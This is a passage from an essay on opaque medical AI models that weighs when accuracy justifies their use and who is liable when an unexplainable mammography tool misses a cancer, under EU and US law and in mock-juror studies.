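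Kidney injury in patients with sepsis is their main example. Even if a model predicted it very well and a drug always prevented it, prediction alone would not show how many of these patients die because of their kidneys and how many from other effects of sepsis. Without knowing that, nobody could say how many lives the drug would save.

Under the proposal, researchers and companies have a continuing duty to explain how a tool works, but doctors can use it in the meantime. This fits the cases in which people partly explained a signal years after a model found it. The proposal's weakness is that it doesn't make anyone in particular responsible for the work. Once a product sells well, its maker has little commercial reason to pay for research into how it works, and outsiders may be unable to do that research without access to the model.

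### Decisions that depend on values

Funer argues that the more a decision involves a patient's values, and the more serious and irreversible its consequences, the more the doctor and patient need to know about how a model's recommendation came about. He thinks accuracy may be enough for detecting skin cancer or reading X-rays, but not for deciding whether a patient can consent to treatment or whether to continue life support, because to recommend the treatment with the longest expected survival is already to assume that length of life matters most.

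Véliz and colleagues also worry that a patient who receives an opaque recommendation for chemotherapy cannot tell what it assumes about how much pain is worth bearing for a longer life.

Funer's scale is useful, but it does not separate diagnosis from values as neatly as his examples suggest. Someone has to choose the score at which a mammogram counts as suspicious. A lower threshold finds more cancers but also frightens more healthy women, and no measurement can determine the right balance.

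Patients in these cases often need only simple information. A company can say that it built its model to maximise survival, or to allow ten false alarms for each additional cancer found, without explaining any of the network's parameters. Durán and Jongsma suggest that a system should list several suitable treatments instead of only the one rated most effective, and that someone should tell the patient about the risks of each. These are choices about what to disclose and how to design the product, so much of the opacity that matters for values is contingent.

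### Whether the argument excuses removable opacity

London's argument is about models whose workings people cannot follow. Durán and Jongsma explicitly exclude opacity that comes from secrecy or a lack of technical knowledge. Neither argument was meant to defend a company that keeps a simple model secret, and neither would work as such a defense.

A trial result is hard to interpret unless a model's developers disclose how they defined the condition it predicts. Pierce and colleagues cite a review of models that predict acute kidney injury, which found 44 different definitions of the condition. Most developers claimed to follow one widely accepted definition but interpreted it in different ways, and many ignored urine output, the part of that definition that best predicts prognosis. A doctor who knows only that such a model is 90% accurate doesn't know which definition of kidney injury it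 uses. Pierce and colleagues insist on clear definitions, even though they think accuracy is usually enough reason to use a model.

Secrecy also makes it harder to gather the evidence that reliabilism requires. Outsiders cannot easily check a model's robustness if the company won't let them run it, and they cannot tell whether a trial's results still apply if the company doesn't say what it has changed. Disclosure would not make the model less accurate, so a good trial result does not justify secrecy.

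Opacity that results from a design choice is a harder case, because removing it might make the model less accurate. The Swedish trial found that AI-supported screening was useful compared with screening without AI, but it did not test whether an interpretable system would have worked as well. A hospital could reasonably cite the trial as a reason to use Transpara now. To justify Transpara's opacity, the maker would also need to show that it had seriously tried a more interpretable design, and that this design found fewer cancers or caused more false alarms.

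London could reply that patients should not have to wait for that comparison. If a tool finds more of the dangerous cancers, each year of delay harms some women. This is a good reason not to require an explanation before first use, but it doesn't justify leaving the tool opaque indefinitely. A hospital can start using a well-tested tool under a contract that requires the maker to disclose what it can, report every change and compare the tool with an interpretable rival by a fixed date.

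## Who answers for harm when a model cannot be explained

A hospital can have good reasons for using a tool and still harm a patient with it. In a hypothetical case, a woman of 52 with dense breasts has a routine mammogram. Her radiologist notices a faint cluster of calcium specks and writes in her record that he is considering a recall. The hospital's AI tool then gives the mammogram a low-risk score without reasons, and he clears the mammogram. Fourteen months later the woman finds a lump, and the cancer has spread to her lymph nodes.

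The radiologist, the hospital and the tool's maker could each have prevented the harm in a different way. What each owes the patient depends partly on whether anyone could have removed the tool's opacity.

### Fault and defect

*Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) describes three routes to compensation. A patient who claims for fault must show that someone fell short of the expected standard of care and that this caused the harm. If she claims for a defective product, she must show that it was less safe than people are entitled to expect and that the defect caused the harm, but she need not show that anyone was careless. Under strict liability, whoever runs a risky activity pays for the harm that results from the risk. Patients usually sue doctors and hospitals for fault and makers for defects.

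Fernández Llorca and colleagues argue that an expert could struggle to prove a fault or a defect even if the defendant cooperates and hands over the documents, training data and logs. Their examples are robots and drones, but the problem is the same in medicine. They quote an expert group's warning that tracing how inputs led to an output "may be difficult, very time-consuming and expensive". The group does not claim that tracing is impossible, but under ordinary rules of proof the injured person bears the time and expense.

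### If the maker had concealed a weakness

Suppose the maker's tests had shown that the tool missed 45% of cancers that appear as calcium specks in dense breasts, compared with 20% of all cancers, but the maker had left this out of the instructions. This opacity would be contingent, because the maker could have removed it by adding one sentence.

The radiologist could not have known about the weakness. But he saw the specks, so a court would probably ask whether a competent radiologist with the same information would have cleared the mammogram. His note counts against him because it shows he had a reason to recall the woman. It also helps her claim against the maker, because it suggests that the low score changed his decision.

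The hospital could have asked for results by breast density, or run the tool on stored mammograms from women who turned out to have cancer. If it did neither, it may also be at fault, especially if it used the tool to replace a second radiologist.

The manufacturer is the most exposed to liability. The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), covers software and makes manufacturers liable for injuries caused by defective products. When a court decides whether a product is defective, it considers the product's instructions and, if the product is meant to prevent harm, any failure to prevent it.

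The woman must first present enough evidence to make her claim plausible. The court then requires the maker to disclose relevant evidence, and can require it to present that evidence in an easily understandable form if that is proportionate. Judges must take trade secrets into account and can keep them confidential. If the maker fails to disclose what it should, the court presumes that the product was defective. The radiologist's mistake doesn't reduce what the maker owes her, though national law may let the maker recover some of the money from the hospital.

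Under the same directive, a maker that controls a tool's updates cannot escape liability by showing that an update introduced the defect after the sale. If a hospital retrains a tool on its own patients' data with the maker's consent, the change still counts as within the maker's control. A hospital that substantially modifies a tool without that consent and puts it into use, or that builds one for itself, can count as a manufacturer.

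### If nobody could explain the score

Now suppose the maker had concealed nothing. It had published the training images and the weights, and had reported that the tool misses 20% of cancers. Outside specialists had tried saliency maps and sparse autoencoders without finding out why this mammogram got a low score, and no test had revealed a particular weakness.

Full disclosure may make the radiologist's position worse. He knew that the tool gave no reasons and missed one cancer in five, so he had less excuse for trusting its score over specks he could see. A court could reasonably blame him for that, but not for being unable to explain the score. If the specks had been too faint for any radiologist to notice, he would probably not be at fault.

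The hospital could not have explained the score either, but it could have required a second reader whenever a radiologist suspected cancer despite a low score, and it could have counted the cancers the tool missed.

The woman can rely on another presumption in the European Union's directive if she sues the maker. If she still faces "excessive difficulties" after disclosure in proving a defect, a causal link or both, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity, the court must presume whichever of these she shows is likely. The maker can then try to prove otherwise.

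If a tool misses a woman's breast cancer, she needs evidence about other patients to show that the tool is probably defective, since a tool that finds 80% of cancers misses one in five even when it works as advertised. Suppose her lawyers obtain the records of 100 women whose cancers appeared as calcium specks in dense breasts, and find that the tool missed 45 of the cancers. If hospitals had reason to expect about 20 misses, the records are good evidence of a defect, and the lawyers can obtain them without examining the inside of the network.

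The same figures help with causation. The 45 misses are about 25 more than expected, so the chance that the defect caused any one of them is roughly 25/45, or 56%. If the tool had missed only 35, the chance would be 15/35, or 43%. Where a court requires a cause to be more likely than not, she would narrowly succeed with 45 misses and fail with 35. She may not need this calculation under the directive, because once she has established a defect, the court presumes causation if the harm is typical of it.

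The directive contains a defence for defects that scientific and technical knowledge could not have revealed at the time. The maker might invoke it on the ground that nobody can explain the network, but this argument is weak because a defect can be discovered without being explained. Anyone with enough mammograms could have discovered this one by counting the tool's misses. The defence would be stronger if the tool failed only in a group of patients so rare that no realistic test would have included enough of them.

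Or the tool may have had no special weakness, and her cancer may simply have been one of the expected 20%. If the radiologist and hospital also acted reasonably, nobody is liable and she gets nothing. The same can happen when two careful radiologists miss a cancer without software. Sweden and New Zealand compensate some medical injuries without proof of fault. Such schemes would help some of these patients without anyone having to explain a model.

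The directive's presumptions apply only to product claims, so she has less help against the hospital than against the maker. In 2022, the European Commission proposed similar presumptions for fault claims involving AI, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

### What applies in Europe in December 2026

Most requirements in the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, apply to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it belongs to a regulated type of product listed in Annex I, such as medical devices, or because its use is listed in Annex III, such as hiring or the triage of emergency patients.

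| Rule | When it covers a mammography tool |
|---|---|
| Product Liability Directive | If the tool goes on the market or into service after 8 December 2026 |
| AI Act duties on transparency and oversight | From 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act right to an explanation | Only if the tool's use also appears in Annex III |

None of these rules therefore covers the woman's case in the first days of December 2026. A patient injured by an older product has to rely on the EU's 1985 product liability directive, which requires her to prove the defect and the causal link without these presumptions.

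*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Annex III systems must now comply from 2 December 2027 and Annex I systems from 2 August 2028. The law firm CMS confirms that the later date applies to AI in medical devices.

Systems already on the market by then have to comply only if their design changes significantly, which gives makers a reason to keep an old design. But systems intended for public authorities, which may include tools for public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

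The duties for medical devices could change again before they apply. The July 2026 regulation lets the European Commission limit some of these duties where product laws already provide equal protection. The Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would also amend the list in Annex I as part of a wider revision of the medical device rules.

### What the AI Act will require makers and hospitals to explain

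The Act requires transparency partly because of concerns about "opacity and complexity", according to *Recital 72* on artificialintelligenceact.eu. *Article 13*, in the European Commission's text as amended in 2026, requires makers to design high-risk systems so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and any known circumstances that could affect it. A maker that concealed that its tool performs poorly on calcium specks would break this rule.

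A breach of Article 13 could also help an injured patient's claim. Under the Product Liability Directive, a court presumes a defect if a product violates a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the type of harm that occurred. From August 2028, a patient could argue that missing information about accuracy is such a violation, but a court would have to decide whether Article 13 counts as such a requirement.

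The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people who oversee a system be able to understand its limitations, stay aware of automation bias and override its output. The radiologist in the invented case could have overridden the score at any time, but he had no way to tell that this was the time to do it. A duty to enable oversight is more useful if the hospital also gives him a rule, such as asking for a second reader when he disagrees with the tool.

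The European Commission's *Article 86* gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of certain decisions that significantly affect them. The right covers only systems in Annex III, so a patient rated low priority by an emergency department's triage system could have it, but the woman whose cancer the mammography tool missed would not. The right also does not extend to the system's inner workings. The hospital must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. If the mammography tool were covered, the hospital could do this by saying that a low score led the radiologist to clear the mammogram.

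EU data protection law gives people other rights to information about automated decisions, but lawyers dispute their scope. These rights mainly concern decisions based solely on automated processing, so they may not apply to this mammogram, which a radiologist also looked at.

### American rules on reviewing software advice

In the United States, whether a clinician can review a tool's reasoning helps determine whether the FDA regulates it. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises clinicians is not a medical device, so its maker does not need the FDA's authorisation. To be exempt, the software must let a clinician "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she does not have to rely primarily on them. Software that analyses medical images is never exempt, so the mammography tool is a device however well its maker explains it.

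The test matters more for tools that use patients' records. A program that calculates CURB-65 should pass this part easily, because a doctor can check every point. A neural network that predicts kidney failure from thousands of entries would have much more trouble. In guidance revised in January 2026, the FDA recommends that makers describe in plain language how their software works, what data they used to develop it and how it performed in testing. A maker can provide all of this for an opaque network, but a doctor would not learn from it why one patient got a high score.

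If software fails the test, its maker has to follow the FDA's rules for devices. Failing does not make the software illegal or make its maker liable when the software harms someone.

From January 2025, another federal rule required companies with certified hospital records software to show users a standard set of facts about the predictive tools they supplied with it, such as a tool's purpose, its training data and any outside validation. This information would have been useful to hospitals that bought the original Epic Sepsis Model. In December 2025 the US health department proposed dropping the requirement, so a hospital that wants these facts would be wise to ask for them in its contract.

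State law mostly decides who pays an injured patient, and neither federal rule settles the question. Fernández Llorca and colleagues note that an American claimant may have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have avoided or reduced the harm. A needlessly opaque design could therefore matter in court. If an equally accurate interpretable tool would have shown the radiologist that the network had ignored the specks, the woman could cite that tool as the alternative. Her case would be harder if the only interpretable alternative missed more cancers, as AsymMirai probably would compared with Mirai.

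### Whether any of these laws separates the two kinds of opacity

None of these laws explicitly distinguishes contingent from irreducible opacity. The Product Liability Directive comes closest. It has one presumption against a maker that withholds evidence, and another that can apply even when the maker discloses everything, if the evidence is still too complex for the patient to use.

But whether a patient faces "excessive difficulties" depends on her circumstances as well as on the model. A network might be explainable, but only after two years of work by specialists she could not afford. A judge can accept that she faces excessive difficulties without deciding whether anyone could ever explain the network. This is sensible, since researchers have not settled that question for any medical model and a court is unlikely to.

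The directive does not state whether needless opacity makes a product defective. Under its rules, a product is not defective solely because a better one exists, so the woman could not win just by pointing to an interpretable alternative.

The AI Act is easier to abuse. Makers must describe a system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", and the people overseeing the system interpret its output with whatever methods are available. A maker whose network cannot explain its output could argue that it has nothing to describe, without showing that it looked for a more interpretable design. Regulators could still object that the maker has breached its general duty to make the output interpretable enough for hospitals to use, and much will depend on how strictly they apply that duty.

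The American test for advice software does not distinguish between contingent and irreducible opacity. A secret formula and an unexplainable network both fail it because a clinician cannot review either one.

### How mock jurors assign blame

American juries decide many malpractice cases, so doctors have to worry about more than written rules. Two experiments suggest that jurors compare a doctor's decision with the software's advice.

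In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 American adults a story about a doctor who received treatment advice from an AI system and whose patient then came to harm. Participants judged doctors less harshly for accepting advice to give standard care than for rejecting it. Rejecting advice to give unusual care, and giving standard care instead, did not protect doctors in the same way.

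In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues tested a situation closer to the missed cancer. They asked 1,334 adults to judge a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. In some versions of the story an AI system had also missed it, and in others the system had found it.

| Participants who sided with the patient | AI also missed it | AI found it |
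|---|---|---|
| Brain bleed | 50.0% | 72.9% |
| Lung cancer | 63.5% | 78.7% |

A radiologist who expects jurors to react this way has a reason to follow the tool even when he doubts it. He is unlikely to be sued for recalling a healthy woman the tool flagged, but he may well lose a lawsuit if he overrules a correct warning. The threat of blame could therefore strengthen automation bias.

Information about error rates reduced the effect in one scenario. When participants learned how often the system raised false alarms, the share siding with the brain-bleed patient fell from 72.9% to 48.8%. The share fell much less in the lung cancer scenario. A maker that publishes its false alarm rate may therefore protect the doctors who use its product, even if nobody can explain any individual alarm.

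Neither experiment varied whether anyone could explain the system, so they do not show whether jurors would be more forgiving of a doctor who followed an unexplainable tool. The participants also judged short written stories, without lawyers, expert witnesses or discussion with other jurors.

### Telling patients that AI took part

The woman in the invented case may not even know that software influenced her result. Rodriguez (2026), in *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose*, proposes requiring American doctors to tell patients when AI plays a meaningful rather than a background role in a diagnosis or treatment decision. Doctors would not have to explain how the system works, and patients would have no right to veto its use or to demand care from humans alone.

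The argument rests on *Canterbury v. Spence*, a 1972 case on informed consent. Under its standard, doctors must disclose what a reasonable patient would consider important in deciding whether to accept care. Rodriguez argues that this includes who makes a judgment. Courts already treat that as important when a different surgeon operates, a trainee takes part or a hospital sends a scan elsewhere for reading. A patient can care about any of these without wanting to know how the surgeon or the trainee thinks.

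The rule would work equally well for a secret model and an unexplainable one, because the doctor only needs to know that the tool influenced the decision. This makes the rule practical, but also means it does nothing to reduce contingent opacity. A hospital could tell every woman that AI helped read her mammogram without telling any of them that the tool performs worse in dense breasts.

It may also be hard to say when a tool stops being a background tool. Rodriguez points out that systems which sort a radiologist's worklist or flag suspicious areas can affect what the radiologist notices. In the invented case, the tool was clearly more than a background tool, since the radiologist changed his mind. But if he had never noticed the specks, he might not know whether the low score had made him look less carefully. A hospital could avoid the problem by telling all patients when the tool analyses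 their images, though they might not read such a routine notice.

Disclosure is useful after an injury because a patient who does not know that software was involved has no reason to look for its maker. Under the EU's product liability rules, she has three years to start a claim from when she knew or should have known about the harm, the defect and the company responsible. The right to compensation normally expires after ten years, so she could lose it if she does not learn about the software in time.

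### Reducing, bounding and delegating

Compensation and notices to patients do not prevent the next missed cancer. Herrera and Calderón propose that institutions take three steps: reduce accidental opacity, limit how people use a model whose opacity cannot be removed, and have trusted institutions oversee whatever nobody can explain.

In their medical example, a national health agency uses a model to rank patients for specialist appointments. The agency reduces opacity by writing clear documentation and designing an interface that doctors can understand. It sets bounds by using the model only for non-emergency referrals and having people review unusual predictions. It delegates trust to a committee of clinicians, lawyers and patient representatives, which audits the model and can recommend suspending it. Patients receive a summary of what influenced their ranking and instructions for appealing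 it.

In the example, the model gives low priority to a 62-year-old with chronic kidney disease. A SHAP analysis traces the error to younger patients in the training data who had similar laboratory results and often recovered without treatment. The doctor overrules the model, and an ethics board later reviews the case.

This is a sensible way to run a hospital tool, but the example doesn't show what to do about irreducible opacity, because someone finds the reason for the error. The example also overstates what SHAP can do. SHAP could show that certain laboratory results lowered the patient's ranking, but people would have to study the training data to learn that data from younger patients had caused this.

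A more serious weakness is that Herrera and Calderón give no test for when to stop reducing opacity and start managing it. A maker could stop trying to reduce it as soon as further research became expensive. Herrera and Calderón partly address this by allowing a system to be sent back to an earlier step after a complaint or audit, which can mean retraining it or replacing it with a simpler model. Calling opacity "irreducible" is then a provisional judgment that an institution has to reconsider when something goes wrong.

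The last step also requires institutions that deserve trust. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) examines the Epic Sepsis Model and three other cases, and uses "accountability vacuum" for situations in which nobody is clearly responsible for checking and correcting a system. Herrera and Calderón acknowledge that trust in institutions varies between countries and that their framework is still a conceptual proposal.

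For the mammography tool, the three steps would mean publishing its results by breast density, requiring a second reader when a radiologist disagrees with a low score, and giving a named committee the power to switch the tool off. All three are possible without explaining the woman's score.

### An excuse for makers or a trap for doctors

Makers may use the claim that a model's opacity is irreducible as an excuse. Under the Product Liability Directive, this is a poor strategy in court, because a maker that insists nobody can explain its tool helps to prove that the patient faces excessive difficulties, one of the two conditions for the presumption. The excuse is more likely to succeed with a regulator applying the AI Act's qualified wording, or with a hospital that does not ask for evidence.

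The opposite worry is that doctors will be blamed for something nobody could have known. Fernández Llorca and colleagues describe the view that, when AI only gives advice, the person using it is ultimately responsible for the decision. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* (Yang, Liu and Liu, 2026) warns that clinicians may be unable to justify either relying on an opaque recommendation or overriding it. It also notes that harm can result from interactions between a model's design, its local setup and its clinical use, leaving no single party clearly responsible.

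In UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), the physicians Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman argue that a doctor's lasting role is to own the risk of acting under uncertainty and to answer for the decision. They mainly discuss treatment, where someone has to choose which risks a particular patient should accept. They add that this ownership is real only if the doctor "still reasons about the decision".

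That condition limits what a doctor should have to answer for. The radiologist reasoned about the specks, so he can fairly be held responsible for clearing them. He could not reason about the network's internal features, and holding him responsible for its score would punish him without making anyone more careful. If the hospital removed the second reader and gave him 20 seconds per mammogram, it should also answer for those choices.

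The two worries are therefore compatible, because they mostly concern different people. A rule that excused everyone whenever a model could not be explained would protect the radiologist, but also the maker who chose the model and profits from it. It is fairer to judge doctors by what they could see and had been told, hospitals by how they tested and limited the tool, and makers by whether the product was as safe as people were entitled to expect.

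If makers face more claims, they may raise prices or keep useful tools off the market, and doctors would then miss cancers in some women that a tool would have found. But makers would not have to pay for every miss, because a tool that misses no more cancers than its maker honestly reported will often not be defective.

Liability could also help settle which opacity is irreducible. A maker that loses several claims over calcium specks has a financial reason to find out why its network misses them. If it spends heavily on finding out and still fails, it will be much more believable when it says that nobody can explain the network.
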